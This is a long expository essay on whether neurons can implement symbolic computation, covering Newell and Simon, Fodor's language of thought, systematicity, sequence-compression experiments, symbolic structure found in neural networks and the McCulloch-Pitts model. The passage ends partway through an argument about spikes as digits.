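# Whether Neurons Can Compute with Symbols, and the Evidence Against a Purely Symbolic Brain

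## What symbolic computation requires of a brain

Symbolic theories of mind describe thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Someone who knows that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale can conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. On a symbolic theory, this person's head contains something like two sentences, and a mechanical process produces a third from the arrangement of their parts. A digital computer works through a formula in much the same way. Psychologists built most of their computational models on this pattern from the 1960s to the early 1980s. The idea of a mental language is far older, and the medieval philosopher William of Ockham worked out a detailed version around 1323.

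Nerve cells carry out most thinking in people and other animals, so we can test symbolic theories by checking whether brains have the parts that symbol processing requires. Computer engineers know what those parts are, and neuroscientists know a fair amount about the parts of a brain. The comparison is difficult mainly because theorists use the word "symbol" for several different things, some of which require very little of a brain and some a great deal.

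### Neurons and their signals

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending signals to other cells. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input. The cell body adds it up, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the output away.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it, and a typical neuron adds up the effects of thousands of them. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think long-term memory is stored mainly in these changes.

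When the total excitation reaches a threshold, the neuron usually fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long that runs down the axon. Because a neuron either fires a full spike or none, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as logical switches in 1943. But in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) points out that a neuron at threshold fires only with a certain probability, which depends partly on the random behaviour of the pores in its membrane. Some neurons send no spikes at all and instead pass on smoothly varying voltages.

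A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A neuron might fire twice a second at rest and fifty times a second when a particular picture appears. The rate varies by degrees, although each spike either happens or doesn't.

Population activity is the joint firing of many neurons. If one neuron fires at 10 spikes a second and its neighbour at 40, their activity corresponds to the point (10, 40) on a plane. The activity of a hundred neurons corresponds to a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, and the point moves as their activity changes. Much of the recent evidence comes from recording many neurons at once and using the point's position to work out what an animal is seeing or remembering. When activity is about something in this way, such as a picture or a place, neuroscientists call it a neural representation.

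### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

Newell and Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the standard definition of a symbol-processing machine in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture (printed in 1976). They called such a machine a physical symbol system. It contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures made of symbol tokens in some physical relation, such as lying side by side. A token is one physical occurrence of a symbol, while a type is the symbol as a kind, so "dog dog" contains two tokens of one type. The machine also has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions.

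Designation and interpretation connect this activity to things outside it. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. A computer interprets expressions in this sense when it runs a program.

Newell and Simon then added some conditions. A symbol may designate anything. Every process the machine can perform has an expression that designates it. The machine can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions stay the same until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and there is practically no limit on how many the system can hold. The stability condition seems trivial for a computer, where a stored bit doesn't change on its own, but it is hard for a brain to meet because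 living tissue constantly rebuilds itself.

Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The claim of necessity is the riskier part, because it implies that any generally intelligent creature is such a system. In a 1980 paper, whose main passages Port reproduces in *‘Physical Symbol Systems’ and Human Cognition*, Newell concluded that humans "are instances of physical symbol systems". Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false, but their evidence consisted of programs that solved problems and programs that imitated people solving problems, and none of it came from inside a brain.

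In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) argued that a thinking system needs symbols to get access to information stored elsewhere. The system cannot gather everything a computation will need in advance, because knowing exactly what it will need would mean having already done the computation. Some small local pattern therefore has to give access to a more distant structure, as a memory address does in an ordinary computer. They added that the system must be able to change one piece of memory without disturbing the rest, since facts about the world change independently of one another.

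In the same chapter, Newell and colleagues expected neural circuits to carry out these functions very differently from a digital computer, so the absence of computer-like parts does not by itself rule out symbolic computation in the brain. They also allowed that a finite creature could fall somewhat short of the full specification and still behave flexibly, but admitted that they had no theory of how far short it could fall.

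### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor arrived at a similar picture from psychology in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes believing that whales are mammals as standing in the right relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. On this view, thinking is a chain of events in which tokens of mental sentences cause tokens of others. The sentences are compositional, so the meaning of each one depends on the meanings of its parts and on their arrangement.

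Fodor meant "parts" literally. When a complex mental sentence occurs in someone's head, its constituents occur there too. Someone who intends to do P and Q has a state that contains a token of the same type that would occur alone if the person intended only P. This is a strict requirement for neurons, because a pattern of activity that meant "P and Q" as an unanalysable whole would not meet it.

The rules respond to the form of the sentences. From "P and Q" a thinker may infer P, and on Fodor's account a single mechanical operation does this by detaching one part from the whole, whatever P and Q happen to be about. If the rules suit the language, they lead from true sentences to true sentences although nothing in the mechanism consults the meanings. That was a large part of the theory's appeal, since it explained how a physical object could reason. (Some philosophers who accept mental computation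 deny that it is blind to meaning in this way.)

A brain that computes with symbols need not also contain its rules in written form. Daniel Dennett raised the point with a chess program that, in the words of a rival program's designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early", though no line of the program amounted to that sentence. Fodor replied by separating the rules from the structures they operate on. The program explicitly represents the positions of the pieces, but it may simply be built to act in accordance with a rule. Failing to find such structures in the brain would therefore count against Fodor's view, but failing to find written rules would not.

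### A machine that rewrites a sentence

A small example shows what all this takes in practice. Imagine a machine with a long row of numbered boxes, each able to hold one word. Boxes 1 to 3 hold "dog", "bites" and "man". The machine's job is to write "man was bitten by dog" in boxes 11 to 15. (It is careless about tense; a better machine would write "is bitten".)

It begins by reading boxes 1 to 3 and classifying each word. It must treat a smudged "dog" as "dog", and must never treat a word as halfway between "dog" and "man". Next it checks that the sentence has the form its rule requires, a noun, a verb and a noun, and marks "dog" as the one who bites and "man" as the one who gets bitten. The word "bitten" isn't in the sentence, so it uses "bites" to look it up in a stored dictionary. It then writes a token of "man" in box 11, followed by "was", "bitten" and "by", and a token of "dog" in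 box 15. The original sentence is still in boxes 1 to 3, so the row now contains two tokens of "dog", and both must mean the same thing. Throughout, something has to keep track of which step comes next and when to stop.

The machine never deals with the sentence as a whole. LibreTexts' *Componentiality, Computability, and Cognition* compares symbol systems to the Jacquard loom, which wove a portrait of its inventor from a long series of punched cards, none of which contained the portrait.

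The same steps turn "man bites dog" into "dog was bitten by man", and they work for any other nouns and verbs in the dictionary. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, there are 100 million sentences of this form. A machine that stored every answer would need 100 million entries, while a machine that used the rule would need to store only the rule, the 1,100 words and a participle for each verb.

Each thing the machine does corresponds to something one could look for in a brain.

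| Requirement | Where the machine needs it | What would meet it in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete states | Telling "dog" from "man" in spite of smudges | Activity that falls into finitely many kinds, which other neurons reliably distinguish |
| Stable meaning | "Dog" means the same in box 15 as in box 1, and next week | A pattern that goes on standing for one thing across contexts and over time |
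| Copying | Writing a new "dog" while the old one remains | A way to reproduce a pattern in other neurons as a token of the same type |
| Binding | Marking "dog" as biter and "man" as bitten | A usable difference between the activity for "dog bites man" and for "man bites dog" |
| Recombination | Applying the rule to sentences it has never met | Reuse of the same elements in new combinations, without fresh learning for each |
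| Addressable memory | Fetching "bitten" by way of "bites" | A store that accepts any content at a location and returns it when something names the location |
| Control | Doing the steps in order, then stopping | A mechanism that selects the next operation and sends its result to the right place |

A brain might meet some of these requirements but not others. For instance, it could bind words to roles but have no addressable memory. Showing that a brain meets one requirement is therefore not enough to show that it has a symbol system, and an unmet requirement is evidence only against the theories that depend on it.

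### Four things people call a symbol

What a theory requires of a brain depends partly on which meaning of "symbol" is intended. Piccinini distinguishes four meanings and rightly complains that writers on the language of thought hardly ever say which one they intend.

In the loosest sense, a symbol is any representation. By that definition, brains obviously contain symbols, and the claim is too weak to be worth disputing.

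In a narrower sense, which goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, a symbol is a sign whose meaning is arbitrary. The word "dog" neither looks like a dog nor results from one in the way smoke results from fire. Since people understand words, some of their neural representations are presumably symbols in Peirce's sense, but that is again far from enough to show that the brain works like a computer.

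Other writers use "symbol" for an amodal representation, one not tied to sight, hearing or any other sense. Piccinini thinks this is irrelevant, because people take in language through the ear, the eye or (in Braille) the fingertips, and a representation could be independent of all the senses without having a sentence-like structure.

Symbolic computation in the strictest sense requires digital encoding. Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types, which the system can reliably tell apart. Under his definition, digits can also be joined into a string with a clear order from first to last. Graded neural activity can produce a sharp switch between categories, such as walking and running in an animal, so an experiment that finds sharp categories in the brain has not shown that the brain uses a digital code.

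Symbols in the full sense, the kind the rewriting machine handles, are discrete representations that combine by rule and whose meaning does not depend on their physical form. This definition is close to Piccinini's strictest sense, although he emphasizes the ordered string more.

### How strong a claim is the language of thought?

The hypothesis, like the word "symbol", is understood in different ways. For Piccinini, a system of representations is language-like only if it has parts that function as subjects and predicates, these parts combine into the equivalent of simple sentences, and simple sentences combine into complex ones. He then ranks versions of the hypothesis by how much they require of the hardware.

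- Representational: some mental states represent things in a language-like way. Nothing follows about how the brain processes them.
- Computational: the brain also processes these representations by computation of some kind. It could be digital, or analog (where a physical quantity varies along with the quantity it represents), or of a kind peculiar to neurons.
- Weak classical: the representations and the computations are digital, and a digital system of some sort carries out cognition.
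- Moderate classical: the digital processors are specialised and the memory is separate from them, which calls for extra machinery to keep track of what lies where.
- Strong classical: the processors also run programs from memory, as a desktop computer does. Piccinini places Fodor's 1975 theory here, along with Newell and Simon's.
- Nonclassical: the brain computes over language-like representations, and neither the representations nor the computations are digital.

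The nonclassical version shares the computational claim with the classical versions but is a rival to them. Piccinini favours it because he thinks the evidence from neuroscience rules out every classical grade.

Weak classicism requires less of the brain than the other classical versions, but it is compatible with the whole brain being one giant finite state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which. That would explain very little about how anyone thinks. The moderate and strong versions explain more because they include a separate memory, but evidence that the brain has no such memory would refute them.

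Not everyone will accept that digits belong in the definition. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) introduces the hypothesis as a thesis about the structure of mental representations, which on its face leaves the hardware open. Piccinini answers that digital encoding was so basic to the classical theory that its defenders seldom mentioned it. This is a plausible reading of Fodor's generation, given how closely they modelled thought on formal logic and the digital computer. It has less force against someone today who claims only that thoughts have sentence-like structure, and evidence that spikes are not digits would do little to change that person's mind.

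### Could, does, and always

Arguments about symbols in the brain often conflate three questions: whether neurons could compute with symbols, whether brains do, and whether all cognition works this way.

Kazanina and Poeppel argue in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* that the brain has the key components needed to implement symbolic computation. This is fairly weak evidence that neurons do compute with symbols because, as Piccinini remarks, anything with enough degrees of freedom could be used for digital computation if someone organised it suitably. Evidence that neurons cannot compute with symbols would be far more informative, since it would settle the question.

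Finding out whether brains compute with symbols requires evidence from inside them, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. People combine ideas, come up with new ones and learn quickly, and these abilities used to be among the best reasons for thinking that the mind is symbolic. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern artificial neural networks have similar abilities, which makes these abilities weaker evidence that the mind uses symbols.

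The purely symbolic account claims that all cognition works this way and that neurons serve only as the hardware for symbolic computation. Fodor did not need so strong a claim. In 1975 he suggested that image-like representations exist alongside mental sentences, and many cognitive scientists now accept a mixture of formats. Someone doing long division certainly follows rules for symbols, but perhaps only after years of schooling. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort and are not born with it. If so, a brain could compute with symbols on some occasions and do most of its thinking by other means. A single clear case of nonsymbolic thought would refute the purely symbolic account, but not the claim that deliberate reasoning uses a language of thought.

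## The case for symbols from thought and language

Psychologists and philosophers inferred mental symbols from what people can do, and later from what infants and animals can do, not from looking inside brains. Someone who can think one thought can usually think many related ones. A mind that assembled its thoughts from reusable parts would automatically have this ability, so many researchers concluded that thoughts must have such parts.

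### Productivity and systematicity

The best-known version of this argument dates from 1988, when artificial neural networks were becoming popular as models of the mind. These networks consist of many simple units and learn by changing the strength of the links between them. Researchers who modelled the mind this way were known as connectionists. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed with them that the units could represent things, but thought the representations lacked structure. A network could have a single unit for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John".

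Their argument from productivity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can, in principle, think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. A brain is finite, so it must produce them all by finite means.
3. The way to do that is to build complex representations out of simpler ones, again and again, so that the meaning of each whole follows from its parts.
4. Mental representations therefore have parts, as sentences do.

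The first premise is an idealisation, since a person has only a finite number of thoughts in a lifetime. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the limit to memory and attention. People can understand harder sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, neither of which changes what they know about their language. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland disagreed, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but nearly impossible to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a sentence modelled on the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, in which a dog chases a cat that has eaten a rat. It also puts clauses inside clauses, but is easy to understand. This shows that people can handle some nesting, but not that they could handle any amount. Fodor and Pylyshyn then moved on to an argument that doesn't need the idealisation.

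This is the argument from systematicity:

1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. So regular a pattern is no accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, anyone equipped to form one is equipped to form the other.
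4. If each thought were an unanalysable unit, having one would give no reason to expect the other.
5. No other explanation is on offer.
6. Mental representations therefore have parts, and there is a language of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the fourth premise with a phrase book. A traveller who had memorised one might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals probably aren't either, because it would be odd to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They called this claim about animals a bet and reported no experiment.

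The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same relation each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the example against the connectionist suggestion that a word's representation might shift with its context while staying roughly similar.

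The argument has a small gap at the third premise. Besides having the parts, the system must accept "John" and "the girl" in either position, which a symbol system with a more restrictive grammar might not do. The fifth premise is much more vulnerable because it covered only the theories available in 1988. A single new kind of system that was systematic for some other reason would refute it.

### Six marks of a language of thought

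Later defenders have put less weight on these two arguments. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, still think them good, but point out that maps are built from recombinable parts too, and nobody would call a map a sentence. They went looking for sentence-like representations where language seems least involved, such as in vision, snap judgements, infants and animals. They use six properties to recognise one:

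- Discrete constituents. "Square" can drop out of "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture the same patch of paint carries both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence. John is the same John whether he loves Mary or Mary loves him, and the role of lover is the same role whoever fills it.
- Predicate-argument structure. A predicate applies to an argument and yields something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
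- Logical operators, meaning separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity. The representations feed into reasoning automatically, without help from a natural language.
- Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these six properties tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no language of thought. They don't require any single one of the six. They also allow a large role for mental images and associations, so their thesis is much more modest than the purely symbolic account.

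Perhaps the most telling experiment on predicate-argument structure comes from Kurdi and Dunham (2021). Participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes and took an implicit association test, which gauges attitudes from how quickly people sort words and names together. Their attitudes toward Ibbonif depended on which shape they had seen, whereas mere association should have left them neutral, because his name had appeared alongside one pleasant word and one unpleasant one. Participants who read a conditional but saw no shape formed no attitude.

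In another version of the experiment, the shape on the screen didn't satisfy the condition, so nothing followed about Ibbonif. Only participants who committed the corresponding fallacy on a separate question changed their attitudes, which would be hard to explain by association. But the participants got the structure from English sentences, so the experiment shows that sentence structure can affect quick, automatic judgements. It is weaker evidence that people think in sentences when they are not using language.

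Experiments with cups avoid that problem. In the simplest, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows the animal or child that one cup is empty to see whether it picks the other. Many animals do. Mody and Carey pointed out in 2016 that this doesn't require logic, because an animal could think "maybe here" and "maybe there" separately, then rule one out. They therefore used two pairs of cups, with one reward in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, the other cup in its pair must hold a reward, while each cup in the second pair only might. An animal that considers each cup separately would choose at random among the three remaining cups and pick the certain one a third of the time. Children of two and a half pass the two-cup test, but only the three- and five-year-olds passed the four-cup test. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose the certain cup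 on nearly every trial in a modified version.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the straightforward explanation is that Griffin has symbols for "or" and "not". But a very simple circuit would also pass the test. In such a circuit, each cup has a unit whose activity tracks how likely the cup is to hold a reward, and the two units in a pair inhibit each other. The sight of an empty cup silences its unit. That unit stops inhibiting its partner, which becomes the most active of the three that remain. The circuit behaves as if it had reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B", but it contains no symbol for "or" that could combine with anything else.

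One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the same process occurs with other material. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda found in 2022 that two-and-a-half-year-olds made the same pattern of eye movements when ruling out an option in word learning, in social learning and in response to an explicit "not". A circuit dedicated to cups wouldn't produce that result. A general-purpose mechanism for competition between options might, so the study rules out some non-symbolic explanations but not all of them.

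### Compressing sequences

The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his collaborators take a more quantitative approach. They propose that people remember a regular sequence as something like a short program that generates it. The shorter the program, the easier the sequence should be to remember.

A made-up code shows how the calculation works. Each sound counts as one unit, and an instruction to repeat counts as two, one for the instruction and one for the number of repetitions. The description length of a sequence is the fewest units needed to write it. Here are three sequences of sixteen sounds, with how often a listener could correctly guess the next sound from only the one before it.

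| Sequence | Cheapest description | Description length | Best score from the previous sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABABABABABAB | AB, 8 times | 2 + 2 = 4 | 15 of 15 |
| AABBAABBAABBAABB | AABB, 4 times | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 of 15 |
| AAABBABABBAABABA | written out in full | 16 | 10 of 15 |

The third sequence does contain small repetitions, such as ABAB near the end, but "AB, twice" costs four units and so does ABAB, so nothing is gained. The last column shows why the approach is useful. A listener who had only learned which sound tends to follow which would find the second sequence slightly harder than the third, whereas on the compression theory it should be far easier. (A listener who kept track of the last two sounds would predict the second sequence perfectly, so a serious test has to include longer patterns.)

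The group's own codes are richer than this one. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) proposed that people remember sequences built from two items by using compression of this kind. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of it in the brain in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*. According to Piccinini's summary of the work, people are better at memorising regular sequences than irregular ones, at predicting how they will continue, and at noticing a wrong item.

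Experiments with geometry give similar results. In a 2017 experiment by Amalric and colleagues, people watched dots appear one after another and guessed where the next would be. The complexity of the sequence in a "language of geometry" predicted their errors. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues let people study a shape for as long as they liked and then pick it out again after a short delay. People took longer both to study and to pick out shapes with longer descriptions. In 2021, Al Roumi and colleagues recorded people following regular geometric sequences, using magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields of active neurons. The signals carried information about the locations, the kind of move from one location to the next, and that move's place in the order, which is good evidence that the brain represents more than a list of positions.

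Sablé-Meyer's team also compared French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults who had no formal schooling and no words for geometric shapes. Each person had to pick the odd one out of a group of shapes. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, people performed most like a model that stored each shape as a list of discrete geometric properties, and less like several image-recognition neural networks.

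Piccinini thinks all this is compatible with at least five accounts of what the brain is doing:

1. It compresses the sequences using ordinary graded activity, with no language of thought.
2. It compresses them in a nonlinguistic form that learning a natural language makes easier.
3. It uses a digital code that isn't especially language-like.
4. It uses a code that is both digital and language-like.
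5. It stores and runs something like computer programs.

He guesses that repeated practice, much of it at school, leads the brain to build a compressed code for sensation and movement. This fits the evidence that monkeys either lack the ability or acquire it more slowly, and that preschoolers and unschooled adults fall between monkeys and educated adults. The Himba results fit less well, since adults without schooling still resembled the symbolic model, so schooling may improve the ability without creating it.

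There is also a mathematical reason for caution. In any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for a given sequence differ in length by at most some fixed amount, however long the sequence is, so a sequence that is very regular in one language will tend to be regular in the other. With only sixteen sounds, that fixed amount can matter a great deal, so experiments can favour one proposed code over another. They are much worse at distinguishing a code from a different kind of mechanism that handles the same sequences easily.

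### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Piccinini objects to arguments that the brain is probably a classical symbol system because such a system could explain some ability and a particular rival could not. He includes Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument among these, along with Randy Gallistel's argument from animal memory. Even if the rival fails, he replies, some other nonclassical system may succeed. Brains are finite, so without outside aids their abilities never exceed those of a very large finite state machine, and there are endless ways to build a system with such abilities, many of them not digital.

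He treats the six properties the same way. He thinks four of them (discrete constituents, role-filler independence, inferential promiscuity and abstract content) occur in many systems that are nothing like a language. "Predicate-argument structure" might mean only that the brain links its representations of a colour and an object. That would explain why people can track a moving object while its colour changes, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues offer as evidence. "Logical operators" might mean only that a circuit does what "or" does, like the circuit for the cups. He concedes that the Ibbonif experiment supports something language-like, though not necessarily anything digital.

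Piccinini accepts that some thought has the structure of language. People talk to themselves silently, and recordings show distinctive brain activity during both inner speech and ordinary conversation. Some of the activity during conversation mirrors the structure of the sentences. It is also hard to see how anyone could learn to follow an argument full of "if" and "unless" without something in the brain that tracks its form. But Piccinini denies that any of this requires digital symbols.

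Someone could say of nearly any theory in psychology that other mechanisms are possible, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues only claim to have the best explanation. The objection has force when somebody can name a rival mechanism that would behave the same way, which was difficult in 1988 but has become much easier.

### What happened when networks got better

Griffiths and colleagues compare people with modern neural networks, the rivals to symbolic models. Many of their examples are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. About 67% of the sentences that the early model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Small networks can also learn to combine familiar words and rules in new ways if they are trained on many short tasks that reward doing so. These networks also reproduce the typical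 ways people depart from strict rules, which a purely symbolic model does not.

These findings badly damage the fifth premise of the systematicity argument, because nobody built a language of thought into these networks. But they don't show that people lack one. The networks learned from text and code that people produced using symbols, so the regularities were already in the training data. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a child learns from roughly 10 to 100 million. A child might therefore need innate help that a language model doesn't, and a built-in system of symbols is one way to provide it.

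Nor does the absence of built-in symbols mean that the trained network has none. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside. A network encodes "cats chase dogs" as a vector, a long list of numbers with no obvious subject or verb in it. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such vectors have a hidden form, which Paul Smolensky had proposed in 1990 as a way for networks to represent structure. Each word (the "filler") has its own vector, and so does each position (the "role"). If "cats" were (2, 5) and "subject" were (1, 3), multiplying every number in one by every number in the other would give 2, 6, 5 and 15, which together stand for cats as subject. The products for all the words are then added up and put through one fixed transformation:

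sentence vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here f and r are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stay the same for every sentence.

To test the idea, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to a network's vectors, replaced the real vectors with the ones from the equation, and ran the rest of the network. If it still gave the right answers, the equation had captured what the network needed. For four kinds of small network on three list-shuffling tasks, average accuracy with the substitute vectors was at least 97.3%. Accuracy was poor when the equation recorded which letters were present but not their positions. The researchers then applied the method to GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. With the best choice of roles, substituting the vectors lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage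 points on average.

They could also edit the model's representation of a sentence. For a sentence about a spy who helped a clever poet, they subtracted the product for "clever" as a description of the object and added the one for "clever" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been about a clever spy who helped a poet. Across 31 kinds of edit, this worked 90.3% of the time on average.

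Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated one way a network might only appear to have structure. It could have one feature for John-as-lover and another, unrelated feature for John-as-loved, so being able to represent the first would not help it represent the second. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving certain pairings of word and position out of the data they used to fit the equation. If each pairing had its own unrelated code, the equation would predict the missing ones no better than chance. It did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

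This supports the case for symbols in one respect. Networks that behave systematically turned out to have the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn said systematic behaviour required, so behaviour was a better guide to internal structure than the sceptics feared. But "symbolic" means something weaker here than it did for Fodor, because the numbers vary continuously and every word is spread across the whole vector. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues had already objected that combining words by this kind of multiplication doesn't preserve the original elements, and so lacks role-filler independence on their definition. The edits weaken that objection somewhat, since they show that the elements can be removed and replaced, which makes them parts in at least one useful sense.

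The structure is also imperfect. The researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produced at its full stop. The program got 71% of sentences exactly right from vectors in the middle of the network, and 96% from the tidied-up vectors that the equation produced. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems but are not quite symbol systems. They are careful not to extend this conclusion to brains, on which nobody has done the equivalent test.

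### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Better behavioural experiments would help a little. Griffiths and colleagues want tasks unlike anything in a network's training data, and comparisons of errors and reaction times as well as scores. The most useful sequences would be ones that a compression code and a simpler predictor rank in opposite orders, as they do the second and third sequences in the table.

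Brain recordings could provide stronger evidence, because the accounts disagree about what happens inside the brain. If thoughts have reusable parts, a decoder trained to recognise "dog" from brain activity when the dog is biting should also recognise it when the dog is bitten, including in new sentences. Success would be evidence against a separate code for every combination, but it wouldn't show whether the code was digital. To find out, researchers would need to test whether activity falls into a limited number of distinct states and whether the receiving neurons respond the same way despite variation within each state. If people store programs for sequences, the activity for "repeat four times" should be much the same for tones as for the corners of a shape, and should be present before the repeating starts.

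Even a successful decoder would show only that the information is present, not that the brain uses it. To test whether a network used a representation, McCoy and colleagues altered the representation and observed what the network did next. This kind of intervention is the most decisive test, but Griffiths and colleagues consider it impractical in people.

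## Whether nerve impulses are digits

Symbolic computation in the strict sense needs digits, and the obvious candidate is the all-or-none spike, which resembles a bit in a computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) built a theory of the mind on this resemblance in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, had been looking since the 1920s for the basic units of mental life, events so simple that each either happened or did not. In 1929 it occurred to him that spikes might be those units. Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician of about twenty, helped him express the idea mathematically.

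### Neurons as logic gates

McCulloch and Pitts treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that could be true or false. To do this, they simplified real neurons a great deal. In their model, a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time, regardless of its previous activity, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. The wiring never changes. The only delay that counts is the one at the synapse, so the whole network advances in equal steps of one synaptic delay.

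Suppose neurons A and B each have one excitatory synapse on neuron C, and C has a threshold of 2. If only A fires, C receives an input of 1 and stays silent. If both fire, C receives 2 and fires one step later, so its firing means "A and B". With a threshold of 1, C's firing would mean "A or B". If B's synapse were inhibitory and the threshold were 1, it would mean "A and not B".

No single unit of this kind can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. The unit would have to fire for A alone and for B alone, so each input must reach the threshold by itself. When both A and B fire, their inputs add up to at least twice the threshold, so the unit fires when it shouldn't. Making one of the synapses inhibitory doesn't help, because that input could then never fire the unit alone.

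A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "A and not B", another detects "B and not A", and a third fires if either of them does.

| A | B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin briefly feels hot. In their network, the "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps. The "hot" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent on the step after that. A brief touch of cold therefore fires the "hot" neuron instead of the "cold" one.

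McCulloch and Pitts asserted, but did not prove, that a network of neurons could match a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, if it also had a tape to write on, and that without the tape it could do less. Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that they are often wrongly credited with proving that networks of neurons can compute anything a digital computer can. McCulloch and Pitts also distinguished their model from physiology. They thought that a neuron's recent activity changed its responsiveness through continuous changes in its threshold, and they denied that the formal equivalence was "a factual explanation".

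### Early doubts

Nicolas Rashevsky, the biophysicist whose group Pitts had joined in Chicago, drew a very different conclusion from the all-or-none spike. If every spike is the same size, a nerve fibre can signal a stronger stimulus only by firing more often. Rashevsky and most physiologists of the time therefore thought that the frequency of spikes, which varies by degrees, was what mattered.

The mathematician John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation in 1945 to describe the design of an electronic computer, but he later doubted the comparison between brains and computers. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he granted that spikes look digital at first sight, but he thought nerves conveyed quantities by how often they fired. He estimated that this method was precise to only two or three decimal digits, while computers of the day worked with ten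 or twelve. Errors would soon overwhelm a long calculation at such low precision, so the brain presumably wasn't doing arithmetic the way a computer does.

One advantage of frequency is that it tolerates mistakes. If someone sends 1,000 as a thousand pulses and one is lost, the receiver counts 999. Binary needs only ten digits to send 1,000, as 1111101000, but an error in the first digit changes the number to 488.

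Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". That year, von Neumann, McCulloch and Pitts debated the subject at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, on The Brains Blog, Piccinini finds three meanings of "digital" in that debate. It could mean that a quantity is discontinuous, that a machine works like a digital computer, or that a code represents quantities by numerals. A spike could be digital in the first sense while the firing rate was analog in the third. Pitts said that digital and analog devices "are not logical opposites" and that there could be a third kind.

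### Cutting a spike train into digits

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, worked Pitts's remark into an argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Digital computation operates on strings of discrete digits.
2. Analog computation operates on continuous signals.
3. Typical neural signals consist of separate spikes, so they are not continuous.
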